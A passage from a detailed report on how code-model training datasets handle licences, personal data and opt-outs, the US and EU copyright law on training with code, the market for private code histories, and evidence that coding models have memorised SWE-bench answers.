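In 2023 few developers of code models filtered by licence. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) looked at popular models of the time and found that only one, InCoder, made an effort to avoid copyleft code. Most of the later datasets have a stated policy:

| Dataset | Permissive | No licence | Copyleft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack | keeps | drops | drops |
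| The Stack v2 | keeps | keeps | drops |
| The Stack v3 | keeps | keeps | drops |
| SWE-rebench V2 | keeps | drops | drops |
| Clean-PR | no filter described | no filter described | no filter described |

The Stack v2 excludes GPL code, which everyone has the right to copy and change, but keeps code with no licence, which grants neither right. This looks odd legally. Lozhkov and colleagues explain that they left out copyleft code because they were unsure how the copyleft community felt about training and there was relatively little of it to lose. Their rule follows what developers probably want more than the rights they granted. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an account of The Stack v3, warns that the unlicensed files in its training set come with no public right of reuse.

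Dropping unlicensed files as well removes a lot of data. The permissive part of the first Stack was 3.1 terabytes out of 29.6. Kocetkov and colleagues trained small models of 350 million parameters on the Python files, and those trained only on permissive code matched the published scores of comparable models on short programming exercises. Models trained on code under all licences did clearly better, so the restriction lowered scores, at least for models of that size.

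*SWE-rebench V2* has the strictest licence policy of the pull-request datasets here. It takes each repository's licence from GitHub Archive and keeps only pull requests from permissively licensed projects. Each published task also names its licence, with 16 different values across the dataset, so users can filter out any licence they have doubts about.

It is much less clear which licences cover the pull requests in Clean-PR. Zhu and colleagues excluded projects under licences such as the GPL from the StarCoder2-style data they built for comparison, but they list no such step for Clean-PR. The fields they specify for its public release include a link to each repository "for attribution" but no licence, and they don't mention a licence check in their conference slides either. They do write that using public repositories calls for continued attention to licensing. Someone who wanted a permissively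 licensed version would have to follow the links and look up the licences of 45,267 repositories.

The missing filter also affects the previous section's comparison of the two datasets, because Clean-PR could draw on copyleft projects that the StarCoder2-style data left out. Some of Clean-PR's ten-point advantage on SWE-bench Verified may come from those projects, though nobody has measured how much.

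### How labels go wrong

Some errors come from the list of licences treated as permissive. The first release of The Stack accepted 18 licences, but three of them (MPL, EPL and LGPL) were weak copyleft, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack*. Someone pointed this out to Kocetkov and colleagues after they had finished their experiments. They removed the affected files from the next release but did not retrain their models, because the files made up less than 0.5% of the Python data. That release also extended the list to 193 licences. Such a mistake is easy to correct, because one change to the list fixes every affected file.

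Copied code is much harder to deal with. Developers often copy files between projects, and the new project's licence file may not record where the code came from. Kocetkov and colleagues kept a file if at least one repository containing it was permissively licensed. This rule keeps MIT files that someone has copied into a GPL project. As they acknowledge, it also lets in a GPL file if someone has wrongly copied it into even one MIT project, however many correct copies exist.

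*Cracks in The Stack* measured how often the labels in The Stack v2 disagree with those in World of Code, a large archive of the version histories of open-source projects. The comparison covered about 61 million files. The two sources gave different labels for 36.9% of them:

| Label in The Stack v2 | Label in World of Code | Files | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Permissive | No licence | 10,257,891 | 45.67% |
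| No licence | Permissive | 9,309,959 | 41.45% |
| No licence | Restrictive | 1,868,500 | 8.32% |
| Permissive | Restrictive | 1,024,095 | 4.56% |

How much these disagreements matter depends on a dataset's licence policy. The Stack v2 keeps both permissive and unlicensed files, so the disagreements in the first two rows would not change its contents. If World of Code is correct, The Stack v2's own rule would exclude the 2.9 million files in the last two rows, just under 5% of those compared.

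A builder who wanted only permissive code would be worse off. Another 11.8 million files had a permissive label in both sources, but they make up only 51% of the files in this comparison that The Stack v2 labels permissive. World of Code lists no licence for 44% and a restrictive one for 4%. World of Code has errors too, and some of the missing licences may exist. The files compared are also a small part of the dataset, so the rates for the rest may differ. Even so, the labels are too unreliable to settle the status of any single file.

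Older datasets had similar problems. Kocetkov and colleagues describe CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions with their documentation, as drawn from permissively licensed repositories, but *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* reports that it contains copyleft code.

Licences change over time, which matters more for pull requests than for ordinary source files. Lozhkov and colleagues scanned only the latest version of each repository's main branch. A pull request can be much older, and the tasks in SWE-rebench V2 go back to 2014. Suppose a project switched from the GPL to MIT in 2020. A filter based on the current licence would label a pull request from 2018 as MIT, but some of the lines in its diff may have disappeared from the project before the switch, so the owners released them only under the GPL. If the project had instead switched from MIT to the GPL, the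 filter would drop an old pull request whose code anyone can still reuse under MIT. Checking the licence file at the base commit would avoid both errors.

Datasets and models have their own licences, separate from those of the code, and developers often combine ones that conflict. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) catalogued conflicts between the licences of models and those of the datasets they use. The most common pairing, in 25.55% of these conflicts, was a model under Apache 2.0 and a dataset with no licence. Another 13.29% paired an Apache 2.0 model with a dataset under CC-BY-4.0, a licence meant for text and images that requires credit to the author. These are shares of the conflicts found, so they don't show what proportion of models have a conflict.

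A dataset's licence doesn't replace the licences of the code inside it. The Stack v3 comes under an open-data licence that permits commercial use, but Hugging Face tells users to also follow each file's original terms. The first Stack's terms, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *HuggingFace The Stack TOS 2023-07*, include the same requirement.

### An MIT project with a GPL file inside

These procedures can go wrong when a pull request changes vendored code, which is another project's code copied into the repository. Suppose a web application that reads spreadsheets has an MIT licence file in its top folder, and its `vendor/sheetlib/` folder contains a copy of a GPL-licensed spreadsheet library. A contributor opens a pull request that fixes a crash by changing one line of `vendor/sheetlib/parse.c`.

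The MIT file at the top of the project doesn't change the terms of the copied library. Anyone who distributes the corrected `parse.c` has to do so under the GPL, including the new line. Whether a filter notices this depends on where it looks:

| What the filter checks | Where the GPL text is | Licences found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository metadata | anywhere | MIT | keeps |
| Licence files | `vendor/sheetlib/COPYING` | MIT and GPL | drops |
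| Licence files | only at the top of `parse.c` | MIT | keeps |
| Nothing | anywhere | none | keeps |

SWE-rebench V2 uses the method in the first row, so it would accept the pull request if it met the other requirements. The Stack v2 does the same when GitHub Archive gives a licence for the repository. Otherwise, its scan detects the GPL only if the copy includes the library's own licence file. The scan reads only files whose names suggest a licence, so it would miss any licence notice at the top of `parse.c`. Clean-PR's description mentions no licence filter, so it belongs in the last row.

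A one-line fix can bring a lot of GPL code into the training data. For each changed file, StarCoder2's format includes the entire old version with probability 0.2, and otherwise the changed part with up to 32 lines on either side. Clean-PR includes the whole old file unless it is very long.

A stricter filter would scan every file in the training example, along with the nearest licence file, as they were at the base commit. It would drop the pull request if it found a copyleft licence in any of them. This would be manageable for Clean-PR, whose two million pull requests change 1.7 files each on average, or about 3.4 million files in total. The Stack v3 also flags files that look vendored, which could help identify pull requests for closer inspection. But if whoever copied the library had deleted its notices, none of these checks would find the GPL. The builder would have to compare the file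 with a large archive of other projects' code.

### Contributors, descriptions and comments

A pull request often has several authors. One person reports the bug, another writes the fix, and reviewers suggest changes. In many projects, contributors keep the copyright in what they write and offer it under the project's licence. Other projects ask contributors to sign a contributor licence agreement, which gives the project extra rights. Such an agreement doesn't set out what outsiders may do with the code, and Hugging Face labels a file "no licence" if the scan finds only an agreement of this kind.

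The licence is less certain to cover a pull request's discussion than its code. A licence file normally covers the software and its documentation, but the description, linked issue and review comments are on GitHub's website rather than in the project's files, so the licence may not extend to them. Clean-PR's gain from linked issues suggests that this text helps make pull requests useful for training. A filter based on the repository's licence keeps or removes the text along with the code, without checking whether the licence covers it.

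Some contributors object even when the licence is clear. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a discussion on the forum of the NixOS operating system, one contributor says they accepted the MIT licence for their contributions, but argues that the dataset doesn't properly respect its requirement for a copyright notice. The complaint is reasonable, because permissive licences require very little else. The Stack v3 partly addresses it by recording the repository, commit and detected licences for each file, so users of the dataset can trace code to its source. However, a model trained on the text may not learn where any particular line came from.

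### Personal data and opting out

Pull requests contain more personal data than finished code, since they are conversations between named people. In StarCoder2's data, Lozhkov and colleagues replaced each participant's username with a number that identifies the speaker only within that conversation, and deleted references to participants from the messages. They left mentions of anyone who hadn't taken part, so if a developer thanks someone who reported a bug but never commented on the pull request, that person's username remains after this step.

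They also ran StarPII, a model trained to find names, email addresses, passwords, access keys, IP addresses and usernames, which may catch some of what the first step leaves. Detection is imperfect, however, and the numbers give only limited protection. StarCoder2's format keeps the pull request's title and can include the repository's name, so anyone with the training text could probably find the original page and see who wrote it.

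Protecting privacy conflicts with preserving attribution here, because a copyright notice usually contains the author's name and sometimes an email address, the kind of text StarPII removes. Builders can reduce the conflict by storing each example's source and licence in separate fields, outside the text the model reads.

The protection differs between datasets. Hugging Face redacted the training version of The Stack v3, but the full version contains the files as they were on GitHub and may include working credentials. *SWE-rebench V2* reports automatic scans for leaked credentials. In the Clean-PR paper, Zhu and colleagues describe replacing usernames only for their StarCoder2-style comparison data.

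Developers can also ask for their code to be removed. They can check whether a dataset includes it with "Am I in The Stack", a search tool on Hugging Face's website, and BigCode's website has instructions for opting out. Before training StarCoder2, the team announced the plan on X and accepted requests until 20 November 2023. After requests from 91 users and organisations, it removed 1,561 repositories. This took 22,066 files out of the source code, or about one in 30,000 if the total was close to the 654 million files in the team's malware scan. The team also excluded pull requests that developers had opted out, but did not say how many.

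The low number doesn't show that nearly everyone else agreed, because a developer had to hear about the dataset, search for their code and send a request before the deadline. Requests also seem to work by repository, so someone who contributes to another person's project depends on its owner to opt out. For The Stack v3, Hugging Face removes opted-out repositories before each new patch release, but this doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded or models they have already trained. The Stack v3 also doesn't include pull requests, so a developer who opts out of it may still have their pull requests in a dataset someone else scraped.

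## Copyright law and platform terms on training with code

A dataset builder needs a licence only for acts that copyright law reserves to the author. Countries differ on whether training a model is one of those acts, and American appeals courts have not decided it for code. "Training on GitHub" can also involve four separate acts, and a ruling on one of them doesn't settle the others:

| Act | Who may be liable | What mostly decides it |
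|---|---|---|
| Copying code to train a model | The developer of the model | Fair use in the US, the text-and-data-mining exception in the EU |
| Publishing the dataset | The builder and perhaps the host | The licence of each file |
| Output that repeats existing code | The model's developer and whoever ships the code | How closely it matches protected code |
| Breaking a licence or a website's terms | Whoever agreed to them | Contract law |

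A company might be free to train on the GPL-licensed spreadsheet library from the previous section and still infringe copyright by uploading it in a dataset with the licence text removed. If the model later reproduces forty lines of the library's `parse.c` and a customer ships them in a closed-source product, the customer may also be infringing, even if the training was lawful.

Copyright protects only original expression, so some code is not protected. When an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, American courts treat the expression as merged with the idea and leave it free to copy. The change from `$` to `\Z` in Django's username rule is almost certainly free to copy, but the rest of the file, which a training example often includes, may be protected.

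### Fair use

Fair use is a defence in American law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. A court weighs four factors:

- the purpose of the copying, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new or serves a different purpose from the original;
- the nature of the original, since factual and functional works get less protection than fiction;
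- how much the copier took;
- the effect on the market for the original.

There is no formula for combining the fair use factors, and even a single judge can change his mind. Judge Stephanos Bibas first refused to decide fair use without a trial in a dispute between the publisher Thomson Reuters and a start-up called ROSS Intelligence, as Sag (2025) recounts in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*. In February 2025 he ruled against ROSS without one. The law firm Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* describes this as the first time an American court decided fair use for AI training data.

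To train ROSS's search engine for legal research, contractors wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled by how well they answered the question. The contractors based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Bibas found that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

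On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld that decision in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc.* (2026). Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court found that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose, to compete with Westlaw. ROSS's advertisements compared the two products directly, and some law firms switched.

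Montgomery-Reeves also pointed out that ROSS's system was not generative. It answered questions with passages from existing court opinions and created no new expression. A coding model writes new code, so its developer can make an argument about transformative use that ROSS couldn't. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court took care to make this distinction, but copyright lawyers expect litigants to test how far its reasoning extends almost immediately.

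The ruling most threatens developers who train on a competitor's work. Suppose a company sells a code-review tool, and a rival trains its own tool on the review comments in that company's public repositories. The rival's model would generate new text, but the two products would have much the same purpose and customers, as with ROSS and Westlaw. A developer who trains a general coding assistant on Django's pull requests is in a better position, because the assistant doesn't replace Django.

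Reactions to the ruling were split. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) was written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objected that the court got the merger doctrine wrong. That criticism matters for software because efficiency and compatibility often leave programmers few ways to write a piece of code.

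In October, ROSS asked for more time to seek a rehearing and described the case as the first appeal on whether AI training is fair use, as PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026) reports. It has since asked the full court to review the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

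Two California trial judges ruled on generative models in June 2025, in cases about books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training the company's Claude models on books was fair use because it was highly transformative. He ruled separately on how Anthropic had obtained the books. It could scan copies it had bought, but fair use did not cover a permanent library of pirated ones. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion.

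Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, largely because the 13 authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He thought training without permission would be unlawful in many other cases, because a model can flood a market with works that compete with the originals. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the plaintiffs have asked to appeal, citing divergent rulings.

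Neither decision binds other courts, and code differs from books in ways that help both sides. Anyone can read a public repository, so the piracy problem in *Bartz* would rarely arise with scraped pull requests unless the data included leaked source code. Code is also functional, which is partly why the Supreme Court let Google reuse about 11,500 lines of Java interface code in Android in *Google v. Oracle* (2021). Bibas set such software cases aside because headnotes aren't code, so a defendant who trained on code could still rely on them.

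Chhabria's theory of market harm is the greater danger for these developers. A coding model can write a replacement for a small charting library in minutes, and some open-source companies make their money by selling commercial licences to code they also give away. A plaintiff would still have to prove that it lost sales because of the model.

### The developers' suit over Copilot

The court in the best-known lawsuit over training on code has not ruled on fair use. In 2022, anonymous programmers who had published code on GitHub sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex, two coding tools trained on public repositories. After two rounds of dismissals and amendments, three claims remained, none for copyright infringement. One concerned missing copyright notices, and the other two were for breach of contract.

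The claim about notices relies on section 1202(b) of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). It prohibits intentionally removing or altering "copyright management information", such as the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence terms. It also prohibits distributing copies knowing that someone has removed that information. Most open-source licences require anyone who copies the code to keep these details. The programmers gave examples of Copilot producing "essentially verbatim" copies of their code without these details.

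Judge Jon Tigar dismissed this claim because the output was not identical to the originals. *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos.* (Sinatra, 2024) discusses this requirement. STM, a trade association of academic publishers, argued on appeal that the statute contains no such requirement. Such a requirement might let a copier escape the law by changing a few words.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the dismissal on 16 September 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (2026), Judge Miller accepted that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of harm to sue. But section 1202(b) forbids removing information from an existing copy, and by the programmers' own account Copilot creates new works that never contained it. Under this reading, someone who pastes an MIT-licensed file into a product and deletes the author's name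 has removed information, but a model that generates a matching function from statistical patterns has not, even if the user sees the same lines without a name.

This reading is narrower than some lawyers had proposed. Six months earlier, Bersh (2026) had read section 1202 in *Beyond Infringement* as requiring anyone who copies a work to copy its notices too. Mullin (2026) welcomed the ruling in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had backed the defendants' position in court.

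Verbatim output still carries legal risk after the decision. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) concedes that AI-generated code can still lead to liability under copyright law or the DMCA, even though CCIA, a technology trade group, supported the defendants. A close match can serve as circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice. An ordinary infringement claim over a long copied passage would not depend on notices, but the author would have to show that the passage was original and that the output copied it. Evidence that models can reproduce specific fixes, covered in the next section, could help show copying.

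The court also left another plaintiff free to raise a claim that matters more to people who build datasets. In *Doe 1 Appellant Brief* (2025), the developers accused the defendants of intentionally removing copyright information from the licensed code itself. The judges treated this "input" theory as forfeited because, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the developers hadn't given enough notice that they wanted to pursue it.

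Dataset builders do edit existing copies, and StarCoder2's redaction of personal data may delete the author's name from a copyright notice. That is closer to the wording of section 1202(b) than anything Copilot does. The builder would still have a good defense, because the law also requires that the person removing a notice knew, or had reason to know, that this would help or conceal infringement. Redacting names for privacy while keeping the original notices in a separate field does little to conceal it.

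The ruling leaves the contract claims for the trial court because they were not part of the appeal. One alleges that the defendants broke the open-source licences, and the other that GitHub broke its own policies by selling users' code.

### Publishing the dataset

A company that trains in private can argue that no human ever reads its copies, but a dataset publisher can't, because anyone can download the dataset and read the original files. The rulings on training therefore protect dataset publishers much less, and the licences matter more.

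GPL files are safer for a dataset publisher than unlicensed ones, because the publisher can include them as long as it keeps the notices and the licence. The Stack v2 and v3 nevertheless exclude GPL files and keep unlicensed ones.

A dataset builder can avoid much of the legal risk of redistributing code by publishing only repository names, commit identifiers and a script that fetches the files. Each user then makes their own copy and is responsible for it. But repositories disappear, so two people who run the script a year apart may get different data.

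### European rules

The European Union has no general fair-use defence. Its 2019 copyright directive has exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Most lawyers think this covers at least part of AI training, though the directive predates today's language models.

Article 3 lets universities, other research organisations and cultural institutions mine works for scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out. But its list of affected rights omits those under the separate EU directive that protects computer programs. Article 4 does cover programs, and anyone, including companies, can rely on it. Even a university lab that wants to mine source code therefore probably has to use Article 4 and meet its stricter conditions.

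Article 4 permits copying and extraction if the miner has lawful access to the code and the rights holder has not opted out. A rights holder opts out by reserving the right to mine the work, and for material that is freely available online, the reservation should be machine-readable. The miner may keep copies only as long as the mining requires. Article 4 does not permit distribution, so it does not protect someone who publishes the dataset.

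It isn't obvious how a developer on GitHub would opt out of text and data mining. Website owners normally use `robots.txt`, a file at the root of a site that lists what crawlers should leave alone, but only GitHub controls that file on github.com. The ordinary GPL and MIT licence texts don't mention mining. A developer could write "no text and data mining" in the README or the licence file, but that may not be enough. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court rejected a photographer's claim in part because a reservation in ordinary English did not count as machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when the copying took place. Language models now read such sentences easily, so a court might judge more recent copying differently.

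The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, builds on this opt-out. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect opt-outs. They must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training data. Providers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements but not from these two duties. According to the Act's preamble, the copyright policy should apply wherever the training took place.

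The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers whose models were on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Most developers will learn very little from the summary. The Commission's template has fields for the names of the largest public datasets and, for scraped material, a list of the most heavily used domains. All public GitHub repositories share one domain, so a provider that scraped millions of pull requests could enter "github.com" without naming any of the projects.

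A group that only publishes a dataset has no duties under Article 53, because it provides no model, but a company that continues training someone else's model on pull requests may have some. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the company counts as a provider if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model, and its duties then cover only the part it changed. Most mid-training uses far less computing power than that.

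Europe may end up treating model output more strictly than the United States. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music-rights society, against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models could reproduce. The court held that the models contained copies of the lyrics and that the mining exception did not cover them. This was a first-instance decision about lyrics, but the same argument would apply to any source file that a model can reproduce.

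### GitHub's terms

GitHub's terms partly fill a gap in repository licences. Under the version in force in 2025, anyone who added content to a repository with a licence notice agreed to license it on the same terms, unless a separate agreement applied. This rule, which GitHub called "inbound=outbound", covers the code in a pull request quite clearly, but the description and review comments less clearly.

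The same terms let other users view and fork any public repository, including unlicensed ones, but only through GitHub's own service. Someone who uploads an unlicensed project's files to Hugging Face needs another legal basis.

GitHub defined scraping as automated extraction from its service. This excluded collection through its API, the official interface for programs, but the same rules on reusing information applied to both. Researchers could use public, non-personal information if they published the resulting work open access, and archivists could use public information for archives. Nobody could use the information to send spam or sell personal data. The list didn't mention training a commercial model, so it was unclear whether the terms allowed it.

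Enforcing such terms in court can be difficult, because a party that sues for breach of contract usually wants damages and has to show what it lost. When X Corp. sued two non-profits that had scraped tweets to study hate speech, a Ninth Circuit judge questioned its contract damages claim, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. A platform has more practical ways to respond, such as limiting the number of requests or closing the scraper's account.

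GitHub's terms gave the company broader rights to users' content than they gave other users. GitHub could store, copy and analyse the content as needed to provide the service, "including improving the Service over time", but had no right to sell it. GitHub and its critics disagree about whether a paid coding assistant trained on public code is an improvement to the service or a sale of the code.

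In March 2026 GitHub changed its terms so that it could train on individual users' interactions with Copilot unless they opted out. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) quotes GitHub's assurance that "We do not use private repository content at rest to train AI models." The words "at rest" limit the assurance to stored code, which seems to leave room for training on passages that Copilot processes while someone works on a private project.

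### Does copyleft reach the model?

Some developers believe that copyleft conditions should extend to models trained on GPL code, or at least to those models' output. If they are right about the models, a company that distributes a model trained on GPL repositories might have to release it under the GPL.

The best argument for applying the GPL to models trained on GPL code is based on memorisation. The GPL covers a compiled program because the program contains the source code in another form, even though humans can't read it. By the same reasoning, if a user can get `parse.c` out of a model with the right prompt, the model contains `parse.c`, and a company that distributes the model distributes a copy. The Munich ruling on song lyrics supports this view. A second argument is that closed models are unfair to GPL authors, who gave their work away on condition that others would share what they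 built from it, because the companies that build these models use the work without meeting that condition.

Opponents reply that the GPL applies only where copyright does. The text of version 3 supports this reading. It defines modifying a work as copying or adapting it "in a fashion requiring copyright permission" and expressly preserves fair use. If training is fair use, or falls under the European exception, the developer does not need the licence and its conditions do not apply. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, took this position when Copilot launched in 2021.

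Felix Reda, a former member of the European Parliament, argued to supporters of free software that year that copyleft exists to counter the restrictions of copyright. If they persuade courts that learning from code requires permission, Reda argued, the owners of closed software, who have far more lawyers, will be able to demand it too.

The opponents have the better case on the model as a whole. A model draws on millions of projects, and it would be strange for one memorised file to put everything under the GPL, particularly since other files would have licences that conflict with it. Their case is weaker on long verbatim output. If Copilot writes out a substantial part of `parse.c`, the result is GPL code, and a company that ships it in a closed product has the same problem as one that copied it by hand. The law remains uncertain on distributing a model that has memorised some GPL files,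 and the remedy could be damages or a duty to suppress those passages instead of the release of the whole model.

The programmers suing GitHub also argue that the licence is a contract. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement and may not excuse a breach of contract. But the programmers would first have to show that the defendants accepted the licence, which is difficult with the GPL because nobody has to accept it just to receive or run a copy.

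### The market for private code histories

Public code is free to download, but AI companies now also pay for private repositories. SmarterArticles compiles reporting on these deals from 404 Media, Forbes, TIME and MIT Technology Review. In June 2026, 404 Media reported that Google had offered some Android developers money for their apps' code and for archived projects. The offer was non-exclusive, and developers would keep all their rights. In August, Google won a bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' corporate data with a $10 million bid. The data includes about 30 million lines of code and a far larger volume of emails and messages.

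Most sellers are much smaller. SimpleClosure, a company that winds down failed start-ups, had handled nearly 100 data sales by April, typically for $10,000 to $100,000 each, and more than 150 by October. One founder received roughly $25,000 for his crypto start-up's codebase. In December 2025, Turing, an AI training company, announced Project Lazarus, a programme to acquire the complete repositories of defunct firms, along with their design documents and testing logs.

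Buyers want the history as much as the code. A finished program doesn't show failed attempts, reversed changes, or bugs that reviewers caught before release. Public pull requests contain some of this, but they come from open-source projects, and commercial software may be built quite differently. A broker's guide for sellers lists pull requests as part of a complete package.

A more complete history contains more people's work, and the seller may not own all of it. In the United States, an employer normally owns the code its employees write as part of their jobs, while a freelancer normally keeps the copyright unless they sign it over in writing. A start-up's repository might contain a login system by a freelancer who never signed anything, a prototype from before the company existed, and a GPL library that someone copied in years ago. The company can pass the library on under the GPL, but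 it can't sell exclusive rights to it. Its rights to the login system may be limited to an implied permission to use the code in its own product.

A careful buyer would match every author in the commit history to an employment contract or a signed assignment, and scan for third-party code. If the company has closed, the paperwork may be gone and the authors hard to find. A seller's promise that it owns all the code is worth little once the company has dissolved, because the buyer has nobody to sue. The contributors may never learn of the sale.

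These sales could also affect the law on public code. In his 2025 ruling against ROSS, Bibas counted harm to a market that Thomson Reuters had not entered, and wrote that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" (Ballard Spahr, 2025). Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for training licences. If other courts agree with Bibas, owners of code can now point to actual buyers and prices as evidence of such a market. The argument is weakest for projects under a permissive licence, whose authors already let anyone use the code without payment.

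## Evidence that models have seen benchmark answers

Leading coding models have seen the answers to at least some SWE-bench tasks. They can reproduce fixes that nobody showed them during the test, sometimes including the comments in the code. The effect on their scores is much harder to measure because the benchmark's 12 projects are famous. A model can do well either because it remembers a particular fix or because it knows the project, and most experiments can't fully separate the two.

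### How an answer reaches the training data

By the time a model trains, a fix such as the one to Django's username rule exists in many places:

| Route | What the model can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The original pull request | The problem, the diff and usually the tests |
| Later versions of the file | The corrected line, with no sign that it was ever wrong |
| Forks and vendored copies | The same file under another project's name |
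| Release notes and documentation | The names and behaviour of new features |
| Copies of the benchmark | The issue, gold patch and tests in one record |
| Agents' published solutions | Working patches, often with every step that led to them |

The original pull request and copies of the benchmark reveal the most because they connect the problem to its solution. A later version of the file reveals less but is the hardest to keep out of training data, because nearly every collection of public code contains recent copies of popular projects, and a merged fix normally stays in the project.

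*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that The Stack v2 contains all 12 SWE-bench projects and 78.9% of the gold patches in SWE-bench Verified. Most of these patches are in the projects' own recent files. In 3.2% of the tasks, the fix was no longer in the project's latest version but remained elsewhere in the collection. Wu and colleagues attribute this to old copies such as clones and forks. The corresponding figure for three Java benchmarks was 10% to 12%.

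A dataset builder can therefore remove every SWE-bench pull request and still end up with a contaminated model. Zhu and colleagues left the SWE-bench projects out of Clean-PR, but they started from a Qwen model that had already trained on a lot of other code.

Tests leak too, as Debian's copy of Django's test file shows. Discussion of the benchmark creates more copies. The SWE-bench leaderboard publishes logs of agents' submissions, and OpenAI's article on contamination prints three gold patches in full.

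### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, usually because the hidden tests required something the issue didn't mention. In one task, django__django-14725, the tests use a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" of Django, and that the hidden tests would check new behaviour. It had evidently learned about the parameter from Django's release notes or something based on them.

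A developer who knew the newer version of Django could have made the same guess, and in ordinary work that knowledge would be useful. But this task uses the repository as it was before the parameter existed, so a model that knows the later version knows part of the answer. This knowledge helps most when a task is badly specified, because a model without it has to guess a name.

For the wider audit, published in February 2026, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The procedure had four steps:

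1. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests.
2. It questioned the target model for up to 15 turns. It could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the target's reply, and it could adapt to earlier answers.
3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the target had revealed, from "none" to "strong".
4. For the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

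All three models revealed details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method changed by a fix in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted the four lines of code that the fix removed, along with the comment above them. The prompt included the identifier and a description of the change, but not the comment.

The Gemini example from the username task is especially convincing because Gemini produced the merged fix, with the `^` that was restored during review. A model working from Grosse's issue would probably have copied its `\A`. Gemini also put the merged version into what it presented as the issue's exact text, where it doesn't appear. It seems to have memorized the corrected code, which could have come from any recent copy of Django, more than the issue.

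The GPT-5.2 example is weaker evidence than OpenAI's description suggests. The task is to stop Django from querying the database when a login has no username. OpenAI says the model output the exact gold patch, and the new condition does match word for word. But GPT-5.2 had memorized only the condition and put it in the wrong place, at the start of the function, before Django looks for the username under another name. The real fix puts it after that step. With GPT-5.2's version, a site that passes an email address in place of a username could reject valid logins.

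The audit establishes that exposure happened, but it provides little evidence of how common it is. OpenAI published no contamination rate, and a search over 500 tasks with up to 15 turns each will turn up the most striking cases. GPT-5 also had the answer while it asked the questions, so it could have hinted at the answer in ways the second judge missed. Such hints are less likely to explain all the findings because the same procedure found far fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark that a later section covers.

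A model that can recite a fix when asked may not use it when solving the task. In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) tested a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, on nine tasks, including the three from OpenAI's published examples. The model attempted each task in five separate sessions. For each of the two Django tasks, it produced five identical patches that matched the gold patch or came very close to it, within six seconds and without seeing the repository. On the Astropy task, its five answers differed from each other and from the gold patch.

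Song's method treats identical answers as a sign of memorization, but repetition alone doesn't show that a model has seen the right answer. Short fixes can be written in only a few ways. On another Astropy task, the model gave five almost identical patches that looked nothing like the gold patch, and none of them could be applied to the code.

OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it re-examined. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details. Another 18.8% tested for features the description didn't mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems. These flaws are separate from contamination, because they lower scores by making valid solutions fail, while contamination raises scores. The two problems interact in cases like `edit_only`, where a model that has memorized the hidden requirement can pass a test that would otherwise unfairly fail it.

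### Finding the file without seeing the code

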